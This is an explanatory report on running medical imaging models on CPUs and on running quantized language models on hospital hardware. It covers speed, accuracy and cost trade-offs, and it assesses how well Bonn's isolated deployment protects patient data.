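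Another method labels a sparse sample of points and reconstructs the rest. *Fast Multi-Organ Fine Segmentation in CT Images with Hierarchical Sparse Sampling* (2025) reports that this method outlines many organs in a whole CT scan in an average of 2.24 seconds on a CPU.

Developers can also shrink the network, run it with faster software or store its numbers with fewer bits. *Efficient Quantization-Aware Training on Segment Anything Model in Medical Images* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tests all three on MedSAM, a medical version of Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines whatever a user marks on an image. Distillation had already produced LiteMedSAM, a smaller version whose image encoder has 6 million parameters instead of 90 million. The table gives the time to outline one marked structure in a 2D image on a six-core laptop processor.

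| Software | MedSAM | LiteMedSAM |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 10.2 s | 1.18 s |
| ONNX Runtime | 5.7 s | 0.79 s |
| OpenVINO | 4.2 s | 0.57 s |
| ONNX Runtime, 8-bit | 4.5 s | 0.77 s |
| OpenVINO, 8-bit | 3.6 s | 0.59 s |

PyTorch is a toolkit for building and training networks. ONNX Runtime and OpenVINO only run trained networks, which lets them merge steps and use the processor more efficiently. OpenVINO is made by Intel and works especially well on its processors. Switching to OpenVINO more than halved the run time of both models without any retraining, so it is an easy first step for a hospital with ordinary PCs.

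The 8-bit versions store the numbers in the heaviest calculations as whole numbers with a shared scale factor, instead of 32-bit decimals. This made MedSAM about 15% faster in OpenVINO and LiteMedSAM slightly slower. Lu and colleagues explain that their processor was not designed for 8-bit arithmetic. Newer processors often are, so the benefit depends on the hospital's processors.

Reusing earlier computations can save more time. The contest version of LiteMedSAM took 591 seconds to outline six structures in a 287-slice CT scan, and Lu and colleagues' version took 142. Their version analyses each slice once and reuses the result, while the contest version repeated the analysis for each structure that crossed the slice. That change and OpenVINO probably account for most of the gain. Lu and colleagues credit quantization, but their laptop timings suggest that it contributed little.

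Preparing the image can take longer than running the network. StrokeSeg took six minutes per patient on the ordinary laptop, including 199 seconds to separate the brain from the skull. Using a GPU only for the network would still leave a wait of more than three and a half minutes. StrokeSeg can save the separated brain for later analyses, but a new patient's first scan still has to go through this step.

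In *Towards Democratising Low-Data Medical Image Classification* (2026), a network of about 1 MB classified an image in a few milliseconds on four CPU threads. Loading and shrinking the original high-resolution skin photograph or chest X-ray raised the total time per image to about 165–220 ms.

### Speed and accuracy on a CPU

LETT-NeXt, a model from Akershus University Hospital in Norway, outlines a whole tumour in 3D from a line that a radiologist draws across it on one CT slice. Radiologists routinely draw such lines to measure whether treatment is working. The model is small, with 6.9 million parameters, and normally processes only a region of 1.8 million voxels around the line.

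Aas, Stenhede and Ranjbar (2026) entered their model, *LETT-NeXt*, in a contest that required models to run on a CPU. On 49 public scans, it took 6.9 seconds per scan on average and 13.6 at most, used no more than 3.6 GB of memory and had a Dice score of 0.79. On the organisers' hidden test, it took 20.9 seconds on average and scored 0.74. The hidden result is the better guide to accuracy because the researchers had used the public scans to choose the model's cut-off.

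The paper also compared five network designs in shorter training runs. Its own network scored 0.72 with 1.3 million parameters and 0.76 with 6.9 million. A different design with 15.7 million parameters scored only 0.72.

StrokeSeg had a Dice score of 0.69 using one type of MRI, which took six minutes, and 0.76 using two. The 300 test patients were in the later stages of stroke, when doctors use the scan to follow recovery and plan rehabilitation, so the delay matters little, but it would be far too long in an emergency. StrokeSeg is research software without regulatory clearance.

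CPU-only contests have helped make general segmentation models practical. *Efficient MedSAMs* (2024) describes an international competition to build versions of MedSAM that run on a laptop. In *MCP-MedSAM*, Lyu, Gao and Staring (2025) later ran five leading entries on one workstation CPU with 8 GB of memory. The fastest, DAFT, took 0.4 seconds per case and had the highest Dice score of the five, 0.872. It uses OpenVINO and has separate models for different types of image. Lyu and colleagues' own model scored 0.875 but took 4.6 seconds.

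A year earlier, the gap between small and large models was much wider. *ScribblePrompt* (Wong, Rakic and colleagues, 2023) introduced a small network that outlines a structure after a user scribbles on it. On a single CPU, it took 0.27 seconds, while the largest version of SAM took 131 seconds. On hand-drawn scribbles, the network scored 0.84 and SAM 0.56, but the comparison is unfair because SAM had not been trained on scribbles. When 16 brain-imaging researchers used the tools, they reached 0.84 with ScribblePrompt and 0.73 with the smallest version of SAM.

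| Model | What it outlines | CPU time | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScribblePrompt | Marked structure, flat image | 0.27 s | 0.84 |
| SAM, largest version | Marked structure, flat image | 131 s | 0.56 |
| DAFT | Marked structures, nine image types | 0.4 s | 0.87 |
| MCP-MedSAM | Marked structures, nine image types | 4.6 s | 0.88 |
| LETT-NeXt, hidden test | Marked tumour, CT | 20.9 s | 0.74 |
| Bédard and colleagues' model | Spinal cord, MRI | about 2 min | 0.96 |
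| StrokeSeg | Stroke damage, MRI | 6 min | 0.69 |
| nnU-Net | Spinal cord, MRI | about 50 min | 0.95 |

The Dice scores can be compared only within a task. A healthy spinal cord has a regular shape and is much easier to outline than stroke damage.

### What average scores hide about small lesions

The Dice score is twice the overlap between the two outlines divided by the sum of their volumes:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

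Suppose a patient has one brain lesion of 20,000 voxels and four of 100 voxels each. A model that outlines the large one perfectly but misses the four small ones still gets a Dice score of 0.99 (40,000 / 40,400). *Component-Adaptive and Lesion-Level Supervision for Improved Small Structure Segmentation in Brain MRI* (2026) therefore also counts how many lesions of 150 voxels or fewer a model finds.

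*Learning to Look Closer* (2025) reports a similar gap in real data. Brain-tumour models had an average Dice score of 0.92, but only 0.42 to 0.44 when each separate lesion counted equally. Some of the small "lesions" in the dataset are labelling errors next to a large tumour, so the lower scores exaggerate the problem.

Small lesions also score worse because the same error at the edge removes a larger share of their volume. If a model draws a ball-shaped lesion one voxel too small all round, the Dice score is 0.92 for a lesion with a radius of 20 voxels and 0.68 for one with a radius of 5. *Automated Lesion Segmentation of Stroke MRI Using nnU-Net* (2026) found that scores rose with lesion volume in every external dataset, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.74. These were ordinary nnU-Net models, so poor scores on small lesions do not by themselves show that compression has damaged a model.

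There is little evidence on whether compression makes the problem worse. StrokeSeg halved its network's storage by using 16-bit numbers and moved the network from PyTorch to ONNX Runtime. The average Dice score changed by less than 0.001. StrokeSeg reports no systematic difference between small and large lesions but gives no figures by size. The lowest agreement between the old and new versions was 0.998, but in a patient with 20 ml of damage, a lesion of about 0.09 ml could disappear without lowering the agreement below that.

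There is more reason to worry about 8 bits and below. Lu and colleagues' 8-bit model had almost the same average Dice score as the original, 0.835 against 0.833, but the results for individual image types changed considerably:

| Image type | Original LiteMedSAM | 8-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| MRI | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| PET | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Microscopy | 0.61 | 0.70 |

Quantization may not be the cause, because the researchers also retrained the model on a more even mix of image types, which would likely help the rarer ones. Either way, the average would have badly misled a hospital that used the model only for ultrasound.

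Compression can also affect a model's confidence. *Reliability-Preserving Compression for Deployable Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) found that low-bit models could keep a usable Dice score while their calibration and maps of uncertain areas changed. This matters if staff use those maps to decide which outlines to check. Smaller files also didn't guarantee that the models ran faster.

LETT-NeXt tends to outline small and faint tumours as smaller than they are. Aas and colleagues did not compare it with a larger model on those tumours, so the network's size may not be the cause.

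Changing the processor can alter results slightly even at the same numerical precision, because processors and runtimes add numbers in different orders and so round them differently. This usually affects only voxels whose predicted probability is very close to the cut-off, but a faint lesion may consist largely of such voxels. Before replacing a GPU model with a compressed CPU version, a hospital should run both on the same local scans and compare how many lesions each one finds in each size group.

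### Which imaging tasks suit a CPU?

| When the result is needed | Suitable for a CPU | Usually needs a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| While someone watches or waits | Outlining a marked structure on a flat image; classifying an X-ray or skin photograph; ultrasound with a very small network | Tracking a target on live MRI; most live endoscopy; large general models |
| Within a few minutes | Outlining a marked tumour on CT; a brain MRI model that takes one or two minutes | Emergency stroke analysis with slow preparation or a large 3D network |
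| Before the radiologist's report | Routine brain and spinal-cord MRI; labelling many structures on CT | Large 3D models in a busy department |

Live MRI guidance is the clearest case for a GPU. *Closed-loop coupling of personalised and foundation models for real-time treatment guidance* (2026) describes a system that follows the treatment target as new images arrive. The system ran three copies of a large model, one for each viewing plane, on a workstation GPU, with only 100 ms between one prediction and the next image.

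For routine scans, the number of patients matters as much as the time per scan. The rewritten program that labels many structures on CT takes up to 14 minutes per scan on a 16-core CPU, so one computer can handle two scans an hour, but ten an hour could require three. At nnU-Net's 50 minutes per scan, ten scans an hour would require nine computers, and a single GPU might well be cheaper.

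## How large a language model can a hospital run on its own hardware?

An ordinary desktop computer with 64 GB of memory can run a language model with about 30 billion parameters. A server with two processors and one or two consumer GPUs can run a 671-billion-parameter model. Whether a model runs fast enough to be useful depends mostly on how quickly the computer can read its memory and how much of the model it must read to generate each token.

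### How much memory does a model need?

The parameters of a model take up this many bytes:

parameter memory = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

| Parameters | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Typical computer that can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 3 GB | 1.5 GB | Laptop with 8 GB of memory |
| 27 billion | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | Workstation with 32 GB |
| 671 billion | 671 GB | 336 GB | Server with 512 GB of main memory, or with eight 80 GB GPUs |

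Files in "4-bit" formats are somewhat larger than 4 bits per parameter would imply, because these formats store some extra numbers and keep some parameters at higher precision. The 27-billion-parameter model that Yune and colleagues ran takes up 16.65 GB, or about 4.9 bits per parameter.

The computer also needs working memory for the text. For every token it has read or written, the model keeps a set of intermediate results, called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. At 16-bit precision, the size of the cache is:

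bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × 2

The first 2 in the formula counts the two lists of numbers the model stores (keys and values), and the last 2 is the number of bytes each number takes. The heads are parallel units in each layer that relate a token to earlier ones. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, puts the cache at 56 KB per token for one 7-billion-parameter model and 128 KB for another. A 10,000-token patient record would need about 0.6 GB on the first and 1.3 GB on the second.

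Long records can need much more memory than that. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the whole breast-cancer records of 183 patients, each up to about 27,000 tokens long. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits used 6 to 13 GB, depending on the record. The cache formula accounts for only about half of that difference, and the rest is probably temporary space the software needs while reading the prompt. A 27-billion-parameter model used 17 to 36 GB, so a 24 GB GPU could load it but would run out of memory on the longest records.

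The same problem affects the claim in *Quantized Large Language Models in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) that 4-bit storage lets a 70-billion-parameter model run on a 40 GB GPU. In the paper's measurements, a slightly larger model used 40.5 to 41.6 GB even on short texts. On the Finnish records, 70-billion-parameter models needed up to 54 GB.

### Why memory speed limits text generation

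To produce one token, the processor has to fetch every parameter it uses from memory. A typical CPU can do about a trillion operations a second but receives only about 50 GB of data a second from memory, according to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, each byte holds two parameters, and each parameter needs two operations. The CPU therefore receives enough data for only about 200 billion operations a second and is idle about four-fifths of the time.

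The highest possible speed for a single user follows directly:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of parameters read per token

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this formula to an 8-billion-parameter model that takes up 4 GB. A flagship phone, with a bandwidth of 77 GB/s, could produce at most 19 tokens a second. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU with 3,350 GB/s, could produce 838.

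The formula is more accurate for slow hardware than for fast hardware. Chen timed a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits on four GPUs. The L4, a small server GPU with 300 GB/s, reached 81% of its theoretical maximum, but the H100 reached only 27%. This is partly because the H100 finishes each step so quickly that it spends much of its time waiting for the CPU to send the next instruction.

### A 27-billion-parameter model on two ordinary computers

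Yune and colleagues tested Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google, using only the CPUs of a desktop and a mobile workstation. The table also gives their results for a version with 2 billion parameters.

| | Desktop | Mobile workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Memory installed | 67 GB | 34 GB |
| Memory used, 27 billion | 25.0 GB | 20.4 GB |
| Wait for first token, 27 billion | 18 s | 85 s |
| Tokens per second, 27 billion | 2.36 | 0.62 |
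| Wait for first token, 2 billion | 2 s | 16 s |
| Tokens per second, 2 billion | 19.4 | 2.36 |

The desktop reached 77% of the maximum speed given by the formula. According to AMD, its processor has two memory channels that each make up to 3,200 million transfers a second. At 8 bytes per transfer, that is 51.2 GB/s, and dividing by the 16.65 GB file size gives a maximum of 3.1 tokens a second.

The mobile workstation did much worse, reaching only 24% of its calculated maximum of 2.6 tokens a second. That maximum assumes a memory bandwidth of 42.7 GB/s, because TechPowerUp, a hardware database, lists the processor with two memory channels at 2,666 million transfers a second. Yune and colleagues attribute the difference between the machines to processor generation and memory bandwidth, but the bandwidths differ by only a sixth. The small model was also eight times slower on the workstation.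 The cause may have been a missing second memory module, which would halve the bandwidth, or a limit on the processor's power. A hospital should time a model on its own computers before relying on their specifications.

A 300-token summary takes about 145 seconds on the desktop and 570 on the workstation, so in an eight-hour night the desktop could write roughly 200 summaries and the workstation 50. The desktop's output would be enough for the morning round on several wards, and the workstation's for one or two.

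Long records would reduce those numbers. A model reading a prompt can process many tokens each time it fetches a parameter, so its speed is limited by arithmetic rather than by memory speed. A 27-billion-parameter model needs about 54 billion operations for each token it reads. At a trillion operations a second, a CPU can read at most 19 tokens a second, so a 10,000-token record would take at least nine minutes, and the desktop could write only about 40 summaries a night. Its 18-second wait in the study suggests that the prompts had a few hundred tokens at most.

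Yune and colleagues generated those prompts from the invented records of 300 patients. The tasks were to summarise vital signs, flag abnormal blood results and judge how urgent a case was. The researchers chose Gemma 2 as a stand-in for Google's medical model MedGemma because a model of the same size needs about the same memory. The study therefore shows that such a model runs, but it does not show whether a doctor could use its summaries, because the researchers did not assess whether the answers were right.

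They also estimated power use from the processors' ratings instead of measuring it. If their figure of 65 watts for the desktop is about right, its processor would use half a kilowatt-hour a night, which costs very little. They calculated that hospitals could train a shared model if each exchanged 22.6 MB of adjustments instead of the full 54 GB, but they did not try it.

### Models that use only some of their parameters

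A mixture-of-experts model can be much faster than other models of the same size on the same computer. Each of its layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) describes Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight per layer for each token. The model has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion of them for any one token.

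The computer has to store all 30.5 billion parameters, since the next token may need different experts. At 4.9 bits each, they take up about 19 GB, slightly more than the 27-billion-parameter model. But the computer reads only about 2 GB per token, so the maximum speed on Yune and colleagues' desktop rises from 3 tokens a second to about 25. If the desktop again reached three-quarters of the maximum, it would write a 300-token summary in about 16 seconds instead of two minutes. It would also read a long record faster, because the model does about an eighth as much arithmetic. These are estimates, but the advantage is so large that a hospital without GPUs should try this kind of model first.

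Using a smaller model doesn't appear to reduce accuracy much. The newer 2507 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B answered 95.1% of questions about the Finnish records correctly, about the same as the best 70-billion-parameter model (95.3%). At 16 bits, it needed at most 62 GB of GPU memory, compared with 148 GB for the larger model, and it never took more than nine seconds to answer.

Developers advertise a mixture-of-experts model's number of active parameters, which is smaller than its total and can mislead a buyer about how much memory the model needs. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B took up about 70 GB, while an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters took up 17 GB. The 4-billion-parameter model handled nearly three times as many tokens a second in total and did almost as well on a set of school maths problems (92.6% against 93.8%). A mixture-of-experts model's speed advantage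 is greatest with one user. When several people use it at once, their tokens use different experts, so the computer has to read more of the model at every step.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference*, ran DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, on a server with two CPUs and one or two consumer GPUs. During generation, the GPUs run the parts of the model used for every token, while the CPUs run the experts, which are used only for some tokens and stay in the server's main memory. When processing a prompt, the server sends the experts to the GPUs too, because this stage requires far more arithmetic.

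The server produced 28 tokens a second at 4-bit precision and 21.5 at 8-bit, the precision at which DeepSeek released the model. With one GPU, it could process a 32,000-token prompt, longer than any of the Finnish records, in 30 seconds. Some of the researchers work for a chip company, so a hospital should ask for a demonstration on its own text before buying such a machine.

Li (2026), in *DeepInfer-Mac*, ran a model of about 750 billion parameters on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory. Most of the model stays on the laptop's internal drive, and the software loads experts as the router selects them. The model generated 0.21 to 0.72 tokens a second, and a 3,764-token prompt took 309 seconds to produce a first token. At those rates, a 300-token summary of a text that long would take between 12 and 29 minutes. Li compressed the experts to between 2 and 4 bits and did not measure how much this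 reduced quality. A hospital would do better with a smaller model that fits in memory.

### How quantization works

Quantization replaces each parameter with the nearest value on a short list. With 4 bits, the list has 16 values. The software divides the parameters into small groups, often of 32 or 128, and gives each group its own scale.

If the parameters in one group lie between −0.7 and 0.8, sixteen evenly spaced values are 0.1 apart, and a parameter of 0.43 is rounded to 0.4. If the group also contains a parameter of 6.8, the values have to be 0.5 apart to cover the range, and 0.43 becomes 0.3. One unusual parameter can therefore make all the others in its group less accurate. Newer methods run sample text through the model to find the parameters that matter most, then protect those or adjust others to compensate. With 8 bits there are 256 values, so rounding errors are much smaller.

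Using fewer bits should also make generation faster, since there is less data to read, but only if the software is written for it. On the L4 GPU, Chen measured 16 tokens a second at 16 bits, and 17, 22 and 58 at 4 bits with three different programs. Zhan and colleagues found that quantized models usually answered more slowly than the originals, because the software converted the numbers back to 16 bits before using them.

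### What quantization does to medical accuracy

The Finnish study is the most useful evidence for hospitals because it used real patient records. The models answered 1,664 questions about diagnosis and treatment, for which a cancer specialist had prepared reference answers.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Peak memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 91.1% | 91.5% | 85.3% | 10 GB |
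| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9% | 79.3% | 72.6% | 13 GB |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% | 36 GB |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95.1% | 94.5% | 94.1% | 21 GB |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.3% | 65.1% | 92.1% | 54 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 94.8% | 11.2% | 81.3% | 54 GB |

The two models of about 30 billion parameters lost one percentage point of accuracy or less at 4 bits, while the two smallest lost six or seven. A hospital with 24 GB of GPU memory is therefore better off with a large model at 4 bits than a small one at full precision. Qwen3-30B-A3B at 4 bits was 14 points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits, and it used slightly less memory.

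Some 70-billion-parameter models did far worse at 8 bits than at 4, even though 8 bits should preserve more information. Zhan and colleagues found the same thing on American medical exam questions, where Llama-3.3-70B scored 73% at 16 bits, 56% at 8 and 71% at 4, yet they describe the loss from quantization as negligible. Qwen2.5-72B, a model of similar size, stayed between 70% and 71% at all three precisions. The failures were mostly in models built on Llama, and both groups used the same quantization software, bitsandbytes. The most likely cause is a poor match between that software's 8-bit method and those models.

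This undermines Twagirayezu and Mitra's main recommendation in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), that 8-bit storage is a safe default. They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a different quantization method, and none lost more than 1.9% of its score at 8 bits on three multiple-choice tests. That result may well hold for small models quantized that way, but a hospital can't assume it holds for other models or methods.

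Their most quoted result at 4 bits is also weak. The medical model BioMistral-7B fell from 21.3% to 17.1% on a set of Indian entrance-exam questions, a relative loss of 19.7%. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. Because the model scored below that both before and after compression, the drop is weak evidence of what compression does. The model probably had trouble giving its answer in the expected format.

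The researchers also warn about emergencies, where Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by 27%, but they call this result preliminary. The test had only 19 cases, and the model graded its own answers. Their evidence on harmful requests is stronger. The same model refused 37% of 450 unethical medical requests at 16 bits and 31% at 4 bits, although it lost almost no accuracy on the exam questions.

Quantization can also change a model's reasoning without lowering its accuracy. Kim, Kim and Goebel (2026), in *When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence*, asked four small models to answer exam questions and explain their choices. They then removed any direct statement of the answer from each explanation and asked the same model which option the remaining text supported. On one set of questions, the original models identified their own earlier answer 90% of the time, and the 4-bit versions did so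 57% of the time. Average accuracy rose from 32% to 37% after quantization, but the 4-bit versions chose the same option as the originals on about half of the questions.

Kim and colleagues compressed their model more harshly than most hospitals would, storing the intermediate results and the key-value cache at 4 bits as well as the parameters. On the other two sets of questions, the explanations got only slightly worse. When they changed the compression method to protect the evidence in explanations, recovery on the first set rose to 88%. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) found that ordinary 4-bit storage made little difference to how consistently small models answered when a case was reworded.

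A hospital should therefore test the exact compressed file it plans to use. It can run that file and the original model on a few hundred local questions, then count how many answers change and how many are right. If the original model is too large for its computers, the hospital could rent a GPU and compare the two on invented records.

### Which computer should a hospital buy?

| Computer | What it can run | Speed for one user |
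|---|---|---|
| Recent phone | 4 billion parameters at 4 bits | at most about 40 tokens/s |
| Desktop with 64 GB | 27 billion at 4 bits | 2.4 tokens/s |
| The same desktop | 30-billion mixture of experts at 4 bits | perhaps 20 tokens/s (estimate) |
| Server with one 24 GB L4 GPU | 7 billion at 4 bits | 58 tokens/s |
| Two-CPU server with one or two consumer GPUs | 671-billion mixture of experts at 4 bits | 28 tokens/s |
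| Eight high-end data-centre GPUs | 1-trillion mixture of experts | 119–129 tokens/s |

The phone's speed is calculated from the bandwidth formula. *MedPsy* (2026) confirms that a medical model with 4 billion parameters runs entirely on a recent phone in less than 4 GB of memory. It also shows that shorter answers can save more time than faster hardware. On an Apple laptop, the model took a median of 8.75 seconds per answer, while a comparison model took 34.6 seconds, mainly because the comparison model wrote 2,727 tokens per answer instead of 738.

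Between the desktop and the large servers, about 48 GB of GPU memory is a sensible target. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) describes a government service designed for that amount because consumer GPUs can provide it. To stay within it, the developers stored their larger models at 4 bits and limited each request to 10,000 tokens. In the Finnish case, 48 GB would have been enough to run Qwen3-30B-A3B at 4 bits on any patient's records, but not to run a 70-billion-parameter model on the longest records.

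A hospital may already own hardware that can run a large model. *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* (2026) describes a research institute that runs a 27-billion-parameter model at 8 bits on a server from 2020 with four 16 GB GPUs. Adding memory to an existing desktop may also be enough. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists a recent mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with 180 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active. At 4.9 bits it would need about 110 GB of memory. The processor in Yune and colleagues' desktop supports 128 GB, and the bandwidth formula gives a maximum speed of about a dozen tokens a second for this model on that machine.

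Independent cost figures are scarce. Wang and colleagues put ordinary server memory at about $3 per GB and the fast memory in data-centre GPUs at about $30. At those prices, enough memory to hold a 671-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would cost about $1,000 for server memory or $10,000 for GPU memory, excluding processors and everything else. Memory prices rose sharply in late 2025, so the real figures are probably higher now.

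For larger servers, *Token-Budget-Aware Pool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) assumes that one high-end GPU costs $1.50 an hour on-premises and $3.67 in the cloud. At these rates, eight GPUs would cost about $105,000 a year on-premises and $257,000 if rented continuously in the cloud. But a hospital pays for its own GPUs even when they are idle, and it can rent cloud GPUs by the hour. Owning them is therefore cheaper only if they are in use more than 41% of the time, or about ten hours a day. A hospital that uses a model only during clinics may not use it that much unless it also runs batch jobs overnight.

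## Does cutting a language model off from the internet make it secure?

Isolation makes it much harder for patient data to leave the hospital, whether by accident or theft. It does far less against an attacker already on the hospital's network or staff who misuse their access. It also delays security fixes, and twice as many software flaws have been recorded in 2026 as in 2025. University Hospital Bonn is a good first case to examine because it has published an unusually full account of building and approving an isolated language-model service.

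### How Bonn isolates its model

The service runs on one server with eight 80 GB Nvidia A100 GPUs. For a trial in July 2025, Nowak and colleagues ran a quantized version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. They have released their software, with settings for smaller models that fit on a single consumer GPU.

When a doctor opens the chat page in a browser on the hospital's network, the request first reaches a proxy, a program that checks connections and forwards only the permitted ones. The proxy sits in the first of Bonn's three network zones. The second zone holds the chat interface and the model, and has no gateway to any other network. Outgoing connections from the third zone, such as login checks, can go only to fixed internal addresses that the hospital has listed.

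Firewall rules on the server provide a second barrier by blocking outgoing traffic from the containers, the separate packages in which the programs run. If somebody attaches a container to the wrong network, it still can't reach the internet. A monitoring program also shuts the containers down if it detects that a forbidden route has opened. A configuration mistake should then interrupt the hospital's chat service for a while without exposing patient data.

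Automated tests check all of this. They try to reach public internet addresses from inside the containers, compare the firewall rules with the intended ones, and look for unexpected network connections or open ports. They also confirm that the proxy blocks unlisted computers and that the automatic shutdown works. The hospital can repeat the tests after every update, since an update can change network settings without anyone noticing.

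The system passed every test, and the monitoring program found no breach during the trial. These results show that the barriers work as designed against the routes the designers thought of. Nowak and colleagues assumed in their design that an attacker had already taken over one of the system's programs, but they report no test in which independent testers attacked from that position. Such a test would provide stronger evidence, particularly about the login connection, through which an intruder might try to smuggle data out.

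### What the hospital's own departments required

Five parts of the hospital had to agree before staff could enter patient data without removing names.

| Who had to agree | What they required or provided |
|---|---|
| Board of directors | Funding and formal permission to run the service |
| Data protection officer | A written assessment of data flows and safeguards, and deletion of chats within 30 days |
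| Information security officer | A live audit, and a document on the software, access controls and security measures |
| Works council (elected staff representatives) | No usage statistics for monitoring employees, and voluntary use |
| Compliance department | Human oversight, openness about AI-generated text, and a training course before access |

The compliance department concluded that under the EU's AI Act the hospital is a "deployer", which uses an AI system, and not a "provider", which develops one or puts it on the market. The hospital had limited the service to helping with radiology text, and the model made no clinical decisions. If the hospital repurposed the model to make diagnoses, it could become a provider, with much heavier duties. The hospital enforces the training requirement at login, admitting only people who have completed the course.

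The works council's condition could make misuse harder to investigate. A hospital that suspects an employee of looking up a neighbour needs to know who used the system and when. The hospital could keep an access log that only the security officer may open, and only after an incident, but the works council would have to agree.

### The one-week trial

Twenty-two radiologists, 17 of them still in training, could use ten ready-made prompts in their daily work whenever they wanted. The first token took a median of 3.13 seconds to appear, and text then arrived at about 25 tokens a second. The median ratings out of ten were 10 for stability, 9 for ease of use and 7 for speed. Nowak and colleagues attribute the lower speed rating to the slow links between the GPUs in their older server.

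The table shows median ratings for each task. A critical error is an invention, omission or false statement that could harm a patient if nobody corrected it.

| Task | Users | Quality (0–10) | Minutes saved | Users who saw a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating text | 2 | 9.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Correcting grammar and style | 13 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Applying radiology guidelines | 10 | 8.5 | 5 | 0 |
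| Simplifying a report for a patient | 7 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Writing a follow-up report | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Putting a CT report into a template | 5 | 8 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Suggesting diagnosis codes | 9 | 8 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Checking and improving a report | 18 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Drafting an email | 5 | 7 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Drafting a report's conclusion | 16 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Nowak and colleagues conclude that the model is safer when it reworks an existing text than when it writes something new. The poor results for drafting conclusions support this, but checking a report also starts from an existing text, and two of the 18 people who used the model for that saw critical errors, one of them repeatedly. The difference between two in 18 for checking reports and three in 16 for drafting conclusions could easily be chance. The absence of critical errors in translation is even weaker evidence, because only two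 people tried it. Even if half of all users would see a critical error, there would be a one-in-four chance that neither of those two did.

The trial counted users rather than answers, so it gives no error rate per answer. It also relied on radiologists to notice errors, and no independent panel checked for ones they missed.

The load was very light, with 40 requests in the busiest hour and never more than two handled at once. The service is now open to a hospital with more than 10,000 employees. If 1,000 of them used it as heavily as the 22 radiologists did in that hour, the server would receive about 1,800 requests an hour, or one every two seconds. We can't tell from the trial how long people would wait at that rate. A week without a detected breach is also weak evidence of security, since there is no sign that anyone tried to break in.

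### What isolation prevents and what it leaves

A downloaded model file could contain hidden code that copies patient notes to a criminal's server. The code would probably succeed on a machine with open internet access, but at Bonn it could not reach the server, even if nobody at the hospital knew the file was malicious. The strongest argument for isolation is that it protects against flaws no one has found yet.

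| Threat | What isolation prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a model file or software component | Sending data to the internet | Altered answers, deleted files, data collected for later theft |
| A flaw in the chat or model software | Direct attacks from the internet | Attacks from any infected computer that can reach the server |
| Misconfiguration | Little, unless tests or a second barrier catch it | An open route that staff believe is closed |
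| Dishonest or careless staff | Sending data through the model server | Reading, printing or photographing what they can see |
| Stored chats | Direct access from outside | A new collection of patient data inside the hospital |

Attackers can spend a long time on a hospital network before anyone acts. In Ireland in 2021, a health-service employee opened a malicious email attachment, and the attackers set off their ransomware eight weeks later. During all that time, an infected PC could reach a model server that accepts requests from the whole internal network.

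Ollama is a popular free program for running language models on one's own computers. According to NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, a flaw in it let anyone who could reach an affected server read parts of its memory, including other users' conversations, without logging in. The attacker could then have Ollama send the stolen data to another server, according to *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances*, an alert from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team. A firewall at the edge of the hospital's network would stop Ollama from sending the data to the internet, but not to an infected PC inside the hospital. Rules like Bonn's, which allow connections only to listed addresses, should block both. Bonn runs a different program, vLLM, so this flaw did not affect it.

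Isolation can't stop misuse by people who have permission to use the system. Lifebit, a company that sells secure research platforms, describes a case disclosed in May 2026 at UK Biobank, which holds health data on 500,000 volunteers. Approved researchers took volunteers' data out of UK Biobank's hosted platform through the normal export process. Lifebit has an interest in criticising platforms like UK Biobank's, but hospitals face a similar risk. A language model connected to every patient record would let a curious employee find sensitive cases in seconds, so it should retrieve only the records that the employee is already allowed to open.

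Stored chats are easy to overlook. In *When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend*, Madrid-García and Rujas (2026) examined a public chatbot for patients. According to its published description, it kept no chat histories, but it did store them, and anyone could read the latest 1,000 conversations without logging in. The developers took it offline after the researchers reported the problem. The records had no direct identifiers, but a hospital's chats often would have them. Isolating the server would keep the public out, but the same mistake would still let every employee read the conversations. Bonn's 30-day limit reduces how much an intruder could find.

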